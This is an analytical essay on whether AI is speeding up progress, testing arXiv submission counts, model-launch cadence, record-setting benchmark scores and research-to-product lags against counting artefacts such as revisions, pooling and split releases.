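Fowlie (2026) simulated a more realistic version, with about 250 new papers a month and a revision after roughly six months, the time a journal might take to publish the paper. The simulation gave about 500 papers for the current month, about 350 for the month half a year earlier and about 250 for the month a year earlier. Someone who repeats the search next year will again find a surge in the newest months, and the surge in this year's months will be gone. Chang's AI assistant had treated the surge in revisions as a real trend and guessed that authors were using AI to revise. Fowlie's simulation produced the surge with no AI and no growth, though he thinks the actual data almost certainly contain some real growth as well.

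The search by latest version found 780 papers for December 2024, although physicists had submitted 815 that month, because revisions moved more papers out of the month than into it. Goldsmith-Pinkham warns about the same problem in his own analysis.

### The rise that came later

After the correction, an increase of about 13% remained for January and early February. Woit put this at two to three standard deviations, which is suggestive but could be chance, and expected the rest of the year to settle the matter. In August he confirmed the increase in *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), this time counting by original date. Over three months, hep-th submissions were about a third higher than in earlier years, and for August alone they were 49% higher.

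Paper counts in other arXiv sections rose at about the same time. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. The count for arXiv as a whole then rose too. Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), a post on arXiv's blog, gives the September totals for 2016, 2024 and 2026, and RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives the September total for 2025.

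| Month | Submissions, all subjects | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 51% | 1.7 years |

Submissions have accelerated, and much of the acceleration is very recent. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* reports 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. Year-over-year growth was about 27% for January to August and 51% for September. The reassuring analyses from the spring were therefore probably accurate for the data available then but out of date within months.

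According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site, the AI section, cs.AI, received more than six times as many papers in September 2026 as two years earlier, while submissions to the other sections doubled. The other sections must have grown a little less than that, since the total including cs.AI did not quite double. Sixfold growth in two years means doubling about every nine months.

A shared tool explains the timing much better than string theorists and combinatorialists having separate bursts of good ideas in the same summer, which would be a strange coincidence. Boboris also names AI tools as one cause, and reports that repositories generally are seeing more submissions per author. The surge is therefore evidence that models had become good enough to make papers much less work to write, but it is weak evidence of how fast they were improving. Steady improvement can produce a sudden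 jump in the count, because a model that saves researchers no time adds no papers, while a slightly better one may add many.

### Rules that change the count

arXiv was tightening its rules while all this happened, which makes its counts harder to compare from year to year. In late 2025 it began to enforce an old restriction on two kinds of computer-science papers, review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. As 404 Media reported, arXiv complained that AI had made papers of this kind "fast and easy to write". Moderators had previously let many through at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, according to The Decoder, so the rule lowers the computer-science count without any change in research.

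Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before then, an email address at a reputable institution was enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). In May, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained obviously unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

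Since 1 October, each person has been limited to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators still have to read them. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so five colleagues who take turns can still submit ten papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the first month under the limit set another record, with 42,152 submissions. One month is too little to judge the limit by, since nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted that month without it.

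All these rules lower the count. It rose in the summer of 2026 despite the earlier rules, which makes the rise stronger evidence that people were writing more papers.

arXiv's total for "submissions" excludes rejected manuscripts, despite the name. On its *Monthly Submissions* page (2026), the total for 12 March was 2,980,812. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere gives 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles available to readers. If the monthly figures also exclude rejected manuscripts, stricter moderation hides part of the growth in what people write. That part can be large. The engineering preprint server engrXiv declined roughly half of what it received in 2025 after a wave of AI-generated papers, according to its *Wrap of 2025* (2025).

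### Polished papers and useful ones

Moderators and readers used to take good writing as a rough sign of good work, because someone who had thought a problem through could usually explain it. An interviewee with data on arXiv submissions told Data & Society, a research institute, that language models may have reversed this, so that good writing now suggests poor work. Fluent papers with plenty of citations can be meaningless, and moderators find this out only by reading them closely. arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable for years but has risen sharply since 2023.

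Opinions differ on whether the new papers are well written. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), citing Forbes, describes one journal where submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and the writing has become worse. Over three and a half years, a 42% rise is 10% to 11% a year, which would have been unremarkable in many fields before 2022. Whether the prose has improved or worsened, readers can no longer use it to sort papers quickly.

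Authors can also raise the count by splitting one study into several papers. The Insider reports that arXiv's moderators are seeing more of these split papers, along with thin papers on narrow topics. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers. If he is right, the additional papers come disproportionately from people whose work contributes least, and the average paper must contribute less than it used to.

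Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that growth in papers might even slow a field down. They argue that readers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known works, so promising new ideas struggle to get attention. In their citation data, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers in fields that published more each year, and new papers seldom joined them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the worry to AI tools in *Could AI slow science?* If science is short of people who can check and absorb results, a tool that produces more results adds to the backlog.

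Theoretical physics in 2026 fits this account. Woit scanned August's hep-th papers, which were more numerous than usual, and saw no sign of better or more interesting work, "rather the opposite". He is only one critic, though, and he looked quickly and already had a low opinion of the field. AI research fits the account less well, because its standard methods keep changing even though the field is very large. Brand found that computer-vision papers now mention convolutional neural networks, until recently the field's main tool, less often than they used to. In addition, citations measure attention, and a field can keep citing its classics while it makes progress.

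### Discoveries as a better count

The best reply to this pessimism is that some kinds of discovery have become more frequent, and a solved problem is harder to fake than a paper. METR used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of discovery in several areas, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. It warns that mistakes probably remain.

Software security changed most. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. For the data-transfer program cURL, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June, and the share in the lowest severity category fell from 7 in 9 to 22 in 36, so trivial finds do not explain the increase. Still, this count can also grow faster than what matters. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities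 disclosed across all software was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit was 10% higher. Some of the gap may exist because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, and some because companies have begun to spend heavily on searching for flaws.

METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is difficult to measure. It counted solutions to problems on existing lists, which leaves out easy problems posed just so that someone can announce a solution. It found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns systems of polynomial equations and appears on a list that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998. The other two, one of them half of a two-part problem, came from a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green.

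METR calls this weak evidence, and a rough calculation on Green's list supports that. Mathematicians settled 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the next eight months or so, they settled three in whole or part, including one that METR does not credit to AI. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in eight months would be about one in eight. A longer list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, shows a clearer rise in 2026, but METR had to guess the solution dates from the years of the papers cited. That list also shows an unexplained increase in 2024.

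In a late November issue of his weekly newsletter, *AI #196* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which METR's note still lists as open. He also says Anthropic has shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds, this one result is better evidence of what AI can do than all of September's preprints.

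Results in mathematics and security show what existing models can do. METR's most relevant evidence on the speed of AI research itself comes from two public competitions. In one, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and in the other they do the same with an image classifier. AI has contributed to both. An AI system set the latest acknowledged record for image classification, cutting the time by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that contest. Progress in the language-model contest has been more regular since September 2025, after a slow start to the year, and METR cannot rule out that some entrants used AI without mentioning it. METR found no clear change in the rate of progress in either contest. It considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding such improvements faster than before and keeping them private, in which case the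 improvements would not appear in the contests or on preprint servers.

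## Counting model launches

The tools that help physicists write papers also help AI companies write software, including the software that trains and tests their next models. If this help is substantial, it might shorten the time between launches. Launch dates are public, and people already use them as evidence. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk in which a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, cites more frequent releases to argue that AI progress has not slowed.

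### The argument from shorter gaps

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Cowen (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, considered the day historic because AI had done much of the programming behind both models. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discloses that he is a member of an advisory council at Anthropic.

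In *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, an extract on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen notes that OpenAI released its new Codex model less than two months after the previous one, which came out on 18 December 2025. Gaps of six months or a year had been common. At the new rate, he argues, OpenAI could easily make four major updates a year. Each model would also help to build the next, which is what "recursive self-improvement" means, so by the third update the gap might be only a month. The pace of improvement might then be five to ten times higher. Cowen accepts that human guidance, legal approval, safety testing, energy and computing limit the pace.

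He infers the pace of improvement from the number of updates. Monthly updates are six to twelve times as frequent as updates every six months or every year, which is close to his estimate of five to ten. He therefore seems to assume that a monthly update would improve the model as much as a yearly one used to.

The gap that impressed Cowen was also not unusually short by then. Epoch AI dates GPT-5-Codex to 15 September 2025, and Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* places its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November. The December release followed at most 47 days later, a shorter gap than the 49 days between it and GPT-5.3-Codex.

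In June, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a more testable version of the argument (Mollick, 2026). He wrote that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies should be releasing models and products more often, including "harnesses", the software that connects a model to files and tools. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other company, even those that had seemed to be catching up a year earlier.

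The contrast between companies gives the argument most of its force. Cheaper chips, published research and enthusiastic investors help every large AI company, so they cannot easily explain why only some would speed up. If launches come faster at the companies whose own models do much of the work, and companies without that help keep their old pace, then the help is a plausible cause. The models need not have any research ideas of their own. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), written the day after Mollick's post, describes a loop that runs through the organisation. Engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write training and testing software for the next Claude, which then makes the tool better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. (Whether this speeds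 up the research itself needs more direct evidence.)

Testing this prediction, though, requires knowing which companies lack the help before looking at their launch dates. Mollick does not identify them separately, and the argument is circular if it uses launch dates to tell the two groups apart. Cowen's column makes the grouping harder, since he thinks the other major companies are on the same trajectory as Anthropic. Any of them can also buy a rival's coding tool.

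### What the existing counts include

Bloggers, investors and automated trackers made most of the available counts. Anthony Segreto, a newsletter writer, made one of the more careful ones, *The Release Clock* (2026), and checked his dates against the companies' announcements. Tunguz, an investor, based *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) on Artificial Analysis's catalogue of models. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) was compiled by software from a public tracker and carries a warning that it may contain errors. The investment firm ARK has calculated median gaps between launches.

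| Who counted | Period | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | 2023 to early 2026 | | | Median gap of 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in early 2026 |
| Segreto | March 2023 to July 2026 | 7 | Flagship text and reasoning models, with a family launched on one day counted once | 8, 12, 24 and 23 launches, with average gaps of 38, 29, 14 and 8 days |
| SwiftAlerts | Early 2023 to June 2026 | 5 | Flagship models and major new versions | In the latest four quarters, 6 by Anthropic, 5 by OpenAI, 4 by Google, 2 by DeepSeek and 0 by Meta |
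| Keenable | 2018 to July 2026 | 10 | Public frontier language models | 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in seven months of 2026 |
| Tunguz | November 2025 to August 2026 | "Major labs" | Models in the catalogue | About 20 a month, with no trend |
| Stanford HAI | 2014 to 2025 | All | Epoch AI's hand-picked notable models | 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025 |

As with the arXiv preprints, the gap between launches adds little to the count, since Segreto's 24 launches in 2025 had to be about 15 days apart on average.

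The counts differ on whether launches are accelerating. Segreto's count of launches doubled in 2025 and would grow by about 78% in 2026 if the first half is typical of the year. Growth in Keenable's count slowed from 162% to 53%, and then to about 12%. ARK's median gap between launches lengthened in 2025, while Segreto's average gap halved, and explaining the difference would require ARK's list of models. Stanford HAI's total fell after 2023 and was roughly flat from 2024 to 2025.

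The choice of which models to count probably explains most of this. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which covers almost anything a company puts out, lists 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days of late 2026. That is about 65 a year, or 13 times the rate SwiftAlerts found a few months earlier. A narrower rule avoids counting trivial releases but requires more judgement. SwiftAlerts excludes "point releases", the small updates that add a decimal to a version number, yet its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

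That judgement affects the comparison Mollick cares about. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both write that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. In Epoch AI's list, Muse Spark was about 6 points below the best ECI score at the time. Both counts include Llama 4, which was more than 11 points below the best score when it came out, so by the same standard they should include Muse Spark.

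The counts are so small that one or two decisions can determine whether a company appears to be speeding up. Anthropic had six launches in four quarters, only two more than Google's four. If a company's launches came at random and averaged four a year, it would have six or more in about one year out of five.

### Pooling companies and splitting releases

The average gap between model launches across an industry can shrink when more companies enter, even if no company speeds up. Suppose three companies each release a model every 180 days, and their launches are evenly spaced. A model then appears every 60 days. If three more companies enter on the same schedule, one appears every 30 days, so the industry's launch rate doubles. More generally, launch rates add up, so the average gap in days is 1 divided by the sum of each company's launches per day.

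Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) describes a growing list of companies releasing models that year. For this reason, Segreto calls the shrinking industry-wide gap between launches largely a composition effect, and gives separate figures for each company. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

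Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because both companies' own gaps fell about as steeply as the industry's. The figures also weaken Mollick's contrast, because they imply that the other five companies together increased their launches by about the same proportion as the two leaders. Gaps of 116 and 103 days amount to nearly seven launches a year between the two leaders, a little over half of all the launches Segreto counted in 2024. Gaps of 29 and 35 days amount to about 23 a year, again a little over half of his 2026 rate. Some of the increase among the other five may come from newcomers rather than from any one company speeding up.

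A company can also raise its own launch rate by dividing the same progress into smaller parts. Suppose its best model gains 12 points on the ECI over a year. The company can release the whole gain in December, or release 3 points each quarter. Since

progress per year = launches per year × average gain per launch,

the two plans give 1 × 12 = 12 and 4 × 3 = 12. The launch rate is four times as high under the quarterly plan and progress is the same. Customers do benefit, because they get three quarters of the improvement earlier.

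Segreto thinks part of the recent increase in launches comes from companies releasing smaller updates between yearly flagship models, instead of saving their improvements for the flagship. He points out that they can make this change only once. He still extends the trend until the industry launches a frontier model every day, around 2029 or 2030, but warns that the projection deserves scepticism. Launches that frequent would be weak evidence of progress in capability unless each still brought a sizeable gain.

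### A recount by company

Epoch AI's list, with data as of 1 September 2026, gives a release date and an ECI score for every model it covers, including small and cheap ones. The table uses these to compare each company's launches and gains over two twelve-month periods, each running from September to August. Models that one company released on the same day or on consecutive days count as one launch. The last two columns show how much the company's best score rose during each period.

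| Company | Launches, 2024–25 | Launches, 2025–26 | Points gained, 2024–25 | Points gained, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 10 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 10 | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 9 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Google | 11 | 9 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 5 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | | 9.2 |
| Meta | 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 22.1 |

Anthropic did speed up, as Mollick and SwiftAlerts said, launching models two and a half times as often. But its best score rose only about a quarter faster, so the average gain per launch fell by half, from 3.6 points to 1.8. Most of the increase in launches came from releasing smaller improvements. The faster rise in scores is consistent with AI helping Anthropic's engineers, but it is small enough to have other explanations, and the scores are uncertain by a few points.

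OpenAI did not speed up by this count. The count differs from Segreto's mainly because it includes smaller and more specialised models, such as the three versions of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI released in April 2025. If a company switches from side products to flagships, a count of flagships will rise while the total stays level.

Alibaba's launches increased exactly as much as Anthropic's, although Mollick saw no speed-up outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba's progress slowed at the same time. Meta launched three times in each period, but its gain rose from 4 points to 22. Across these companies, a change in launch rate is a poor guide even to whether progress sped up or slowed down.

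The list is biased because it contains only models with enough benchmark results to score. If testers paid more attention to Alibaba's models in 2026, for example, that alone would raise the company's count. The points also favour companies that start behind. Meta, for instance, could learn from rivals that had already reached the scores it was aiming for.

Launches and scores in the two months after Mollick's post did not support the contrast he drew. Between 19 June and 13 August, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each launched twice, as did Anthropic, while OpenAI launched once. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that since early June, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai had all come within single digits of the top score on its index. Eight weeks is too short a period to establish a trend, but the companies without the supposed advantage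 were not visibly falling behind.

### Other reasons to launch more often

Competition gives every company a reason to release improvements early. Arena is a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI found that the top models of four companies were within 25 points of each other there in March 2026. The points work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's model, at 1,503, would win about 53% of comparisons with OpenAI's, at 1,481. When rivals are this close, a company that saves a year of improvements for one launch will be behind for most of that year. Segreto adds that API customers can switch quickly, so a slow company loses revenue within months.

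Competition should lead to more frequent launches with smaller gains, as at Anthropic and Alibaba. The strong form of AI assistance should lead to more frequent launches with gains that stay the same or grow. Segreto proposes much the same test, and so far the gains have mostly shrunk.

With more money and staff, a company can shorten the gaps between launches without making any project faster. If its only team needs twelve months to make a model, it launches once a year. If it hires three more teams and starts them three months apart, it launches every three months, although each model still takes twelve months. Detecting AI assistance would require knowing how long each project took, which can't be worked out from launch dates alone because the start dates are missing.

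A seven-week gap between two launches does not mean that the second model took seven weeks to make. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, in a description of Codex, that the rapid improvements build on research projects lasting months or years. OpenAI also says that Codex speeds those projects up.

SwiftAlerts considers two further developments consistent with AI assistance. Well-known researchers have moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing has become cheaper. FlashAttention-4, a program published in March 2026, uses 71% of the capacity of one of Nvidia's leading chips, and lower costs allow more training runs per quarter. Both developments are better seen as rival explanations, since companies could train more models with cheaper computing or more talented people even if AI wrote none of their code. The researchers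 SwiftAlerts names also moved in the week of its post, too late to have affected the launches it counted.

Product tiers, which are versions of a model sold at different sizes and prices, also add launches. Google sold Gemini 4 as Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon before adding Neon in November 2026 (Willison, 2026). Tiers released on the same day are one launch in a careful count, but a company can also spread them out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later, which makes two launches under Segreto's rule.

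Following a single tier removes this effect. From Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 that November, Anthropic updated Opus every 93 days on average. From then until Opus 5 in July 2026, the average was about 60 days. That is a real change, but smaller than the near-halving of Anthropic's overall gap between launches. Even this measure depends on the starting date, because Anthropic had gone almost 15 months without updating Opus before Opus 4, while it improved Sonnet.

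Gaps can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to the speed of research, as when a company delays or cancels a launch over safety concerns.

### Counting only record-setting models

A natural improvement is to count only models that score higher than every earlier one. This excludes cheap tiers, minor updates and newcomers' models that merely catch up. It also lets the person counting use a score that someone else has calculated instead of deciding which models are flagships.

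In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an analysis of how many days each model that topped the ECI led before the next one took over. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

Nearly all of the apparent acceleration, a fall from a year to seven weeks, happened when GPT-4 lost its lead. According to the dates and scores in the September list, six models set records in 2024, seven in 2025, and four in the part of 2026 it covers. The 2024 models led for an average of 66 days, the 2025 models for 44, and the first three of 2026 for 41.

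| Year | Launches (Segreto) | Record-setting models | Rise in the record | Rise per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 6 | 16.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 2025 | 24 | 7 | 12.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 2026, to mid-August | 23 (to mid-July) | 4 | 7.4 points | 1.9 points |

Launches doubled in 2025, but the number of records hardly changed, so most of the extra launches were of models that improved on their own company's earlier models but not on the best in the field. The record rose fastest in 2024, the year with the fewest launches, because the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, together added almost 13 points.

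Tunguz found a similar pattern with a different index, from Artificial Analysis. From November 2025 to August 2026, monthly releases were flat, while the best score on the index rose by about two-thirds. Gains of at least 3 points came about every three and a half months.

Even a count of records has several defects. One is that a company can still raise the count by splitting one advance into several releases. If the company in the earlier example leads the field, each of its four 3-point releases sets a record, so splitting quadruples its records as well as its launches. Something like this may already happen. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro, a version that works longer on each question, in October. GPT-5 Pro counts as a new record with a gain of 0.29 points.

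Competition also increases the number of records, even if no company improves faster. Suppose two companies each improve their best model by 12 points once a year, one in January and the other in July. If the first scores 100 in January, the second scores 106 in July and the first scores 112 the following January, the record changes every six months. With only one of the companies, the record would change once a year but still rise by 12 points a year.

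In an article on Epoch AI's analysis, The Decoder interprets the short leads partly as a sign of fiercer competition and says the lead changed hands 17 times. But 17 is the number of models that took the lead, and in the September list only nine of them moved it from one company to another. OpenAI set the other eight records by beating its own previous model, which it did more often than rivals took the lead from it. It held the lead for 200 days from September 2024, 216 from April 2025 and 180 from December 2025, with short Google leads in between.

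Whether a model set a record can also depend on when one checks. Epoch AI treats any increase as a new lead, even if well within the margin of error, and recalculates old scores as new benchmarks come in. When Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's announcement that the model had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161 points to 160. In the data for Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro still led, with 161.29 points to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, with 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch AI expects that several leads would last somewhat longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

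Finally, each record counts once, regardless of its size. According to Globaïa, which charts Epoch AI's data, a jump in November 2026 took the best score to 174 points, and a record count gives that jump the same weight as GPT-5 Pro's gain of 0.29 points. Weighting each record by the points it added would correct this, but a year's weighted records add up to the rise in the best score over that year. That sum is the ECI's own measure of progress, and the number of launches doesn't affect it.

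## How long a research result takes to reach a product

Launch dates don't show when work on a model began, but the publication date of the underlying research can serve as a substitute. The research-to-product lag is the time from the first public account of a method to its first use in a released product. Many people take a shrinking lag as a sign that AI progress is speeding up.

A shrinking lag between research and products makes products improve faster, but only temporarily, because the lag can't fall below zero. Suppose research improves by 10 points a year on some scale, and products always contain the research of three years earlier. Products also improve by 10 points a year. If the lag then falls steadily from three years to one over four years, products incorporate six years of research in that time and improve by 60 points, or 15 a year. Once the lag settles at one year, they return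 to 10 points a year. Research improves at the same rate throughout.

### Seven years or twenty

Economists measured such lags long before the current AI boom. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives by questionnaire and interview at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. The firms accounted for about a third of those industries' sales. The executives said that about 11% of the new products and 9% of the new processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later without recent academic research.

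These innovations took an average of 7.0 years to go from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction. The average was 4.2 years for instrument makers, 9.8 for metals firms and 7.0 for information processing, the industry closest to AI.

These figures depend on how Mansfield measured the lag. If a product needed several findings, he measured from the last one, so measuring from the first would give a longer lag. He also defined "recent" research as research from the 15 years before the product, so no lag in his data can exceed 15 years. This limit may not matter much, since an earlier study without it found an average of 7.2 years, though that study differed from his in other ways.

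Larger firms took longer to turn research into products. In the equation Mansfield fitted to his data, the lag is about 6 years for a firm outside the metals industry with sales of $1 billion, and about 9.5 years for one with sales of $10 billion. The average lag could therefore fall without any firm becoming faster, if smaller firms brought out a larger share of new products. The equation explains only 30% of the variation between firms.

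Mansfield's short update, *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998), repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986–1994. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, the lag had become significantly shorter, but the summary gives no figure. The 15-year limit cannot explain the change, because both surveys used it. The mix of industries might explain some of it. The second survey replaced oil with machinery, but the first had no reliable lag for oil, so machinery may have been added to the average without any industry being removed.

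Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, arrived at a much longer lag, of roughly 20 years. He tested whether the amount of academic science available to manufacturing industries could explain their later productivity. Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, describe how this kind of measure works:

1. They take the number of papers published worldwide each year in each scientific field, from the journals that list and summarise new papers. Most of the series begin early in the twentieth century and end in 1983.
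2. They add the years up into a stock of knowledge for each field, in which older papers gradually lose weight.
3. For each industry, they multiply each field's stock, as it stood some years earlier, by the number of scientists from that field whom the industry employs. The sum over all fields is the knowledge that the industry can draw on.
4. They try different delays in step 3 and keep those at which knowledge has a clear statistical effect.

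Adams estimated that academic technology affected productivity after about 10 years, and that science reaching an industry through other industries took about 30. Adams and Sveikauskas studied the growth of industries' labour and capital instead of their productivity, and settled on delays of 5–10 years for computer science and engineering and 20–30 years for basic sciences such as physics and chemistry. These estimates are rough because they come from at most 15 manufacturing industries and are fitted to data in which most variables grow together.

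The estimates of 7 and 20 years are compatible because they measure the time to different events. Mansfield measured the time until the first sale, while Adams measured the time until an industry had absorbed the knowledge and become measurably more productive, which requires many firms to use a product and learn to use it well. Adams's method also relies on an assumption found in paper counts. Adams and Sveikauskas accept that papers differ in value but expect the differences to average out in large samples, which works over several decades only if the average paper's value stays the same.

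### Four AI methods from paper to product

*Attention Is All You Need*, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues posted on 12 June 2017, introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. On 25 October 2019, Google announced that its search engine was using BERT, a transformer-based language model, for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. ChatGPT, which also uses a transformer, followed on 30 November 2022.

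On the same day as the transformer paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions are used to train the program. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and on 27 January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT models the default in its API. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

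Latent diffusion is a method for generating images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* on 20 December 2021. The company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022.

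On 28 January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed that a large language model solves more arithmetic and reasoning problems if the prompt includes a few examples worked out step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. About two years and seven months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

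The table gives the lags in months, counted from calendar month to calendar month. The last column counts from an older paper on the same idea. For the transformer, this is a 2014 paper on attention by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio. For diffusion, it is a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. For chain of thought, it is a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues, who trained a model to explain its steps in algebra problems. For human preferences, it is a 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues.

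| Method | Main paper to early product | Main paper to ChatGPT | Older paper to early product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 8 (Stable Diffusion) | | 89 |
| Transformer | 28 (Google Search) | 65 | 61 |
| Chain of thought | 32 (o1) | 32 (o1 ran in ChatGPT) | 88 |
| Human preferences | 55 (InstructGPT) | 65 | 124 |

The ranking depends on which dates are used for the start and end of the lag. The transformer took slightly less time than chain of thought to reach a product if that product is Google Search, but twice as long if it is ChatGPT. Latent diffusion has by far the shortest lag when counted from 2021. Counted from the first diffusion model, its lag is 89 months, longer than the transformer's.

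Mansfield's rule would shorten some of these lags. Google also needed the method for training BERT, which its researchers published in October 2018. The lag from that publication to Google Search is 12 months instead of 28. The rule can't be applied to o1 because OpenAI never published the model's full training method.

Even the "early product" column depends on judgement. OpenAI said in January 2022 that customers had been testing InstructGPT in its API for more than a year, which would cut the lag for human preferences from 55 months to 43 or less. Chain-of-thought prompting arguably had no lag, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could copy the examples into a request on the day the paper appeared. Other products may have used some of these methods earlier without their makers saying so.

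A more recent method is Muon, an optimiser, or procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Keller Jordan introduced it in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Nine months later, in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which it had trained with a modified version of Muon. Moonshot had already published the weights of a smaller model trained with Muon in February 2025, so the lag was four months if that model counts as a product.

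In order of publication, the lags to an early product are 28 and 55 months for the two 2017 methods, 8 months for the 2021 method, 32 months for the 2022 method, and 9 months for Muon. Five famous methods are too few to establish the apparent decline. They are also famous largely because successful products used them, so the list leaves out every idea that no product has used yet.

The lag may nonetheless have become shorter because AI companies now have products and customers. When the paper on human preferences appeared in 2017, OpenAI had nothing to sell, and it did not open its API until June 2020. More than half of the 55-month lag had passed by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week.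 A company with customers on this scale can deliver a new method in its next model update. That would be a real reduction in the lag, but one that companies can make only once.

These lags are not directly comparable with Mansfield's 7.0 years for information processing, so they don't show that AI is several times faster. Mansfield asked about all of a firm's products that depended on recent academic work, while the five methods here are highlights. He also studied findings that passed from universities to firms. The transformer, human preferences and chain of thought came mainly from company laboratories, whose researchers work for the same organisation as the people who build the products. Only latent diffusion came mainly from universities, and its eight-month lag is a single case.

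### Why recent lags look short

If an idea published two years ago has already reached a product, it took two years or less. Ideas that take longer aren't counted yet, so the measured average lag is shorter for more recent ideas even if the time from publication to product hasn't changed.

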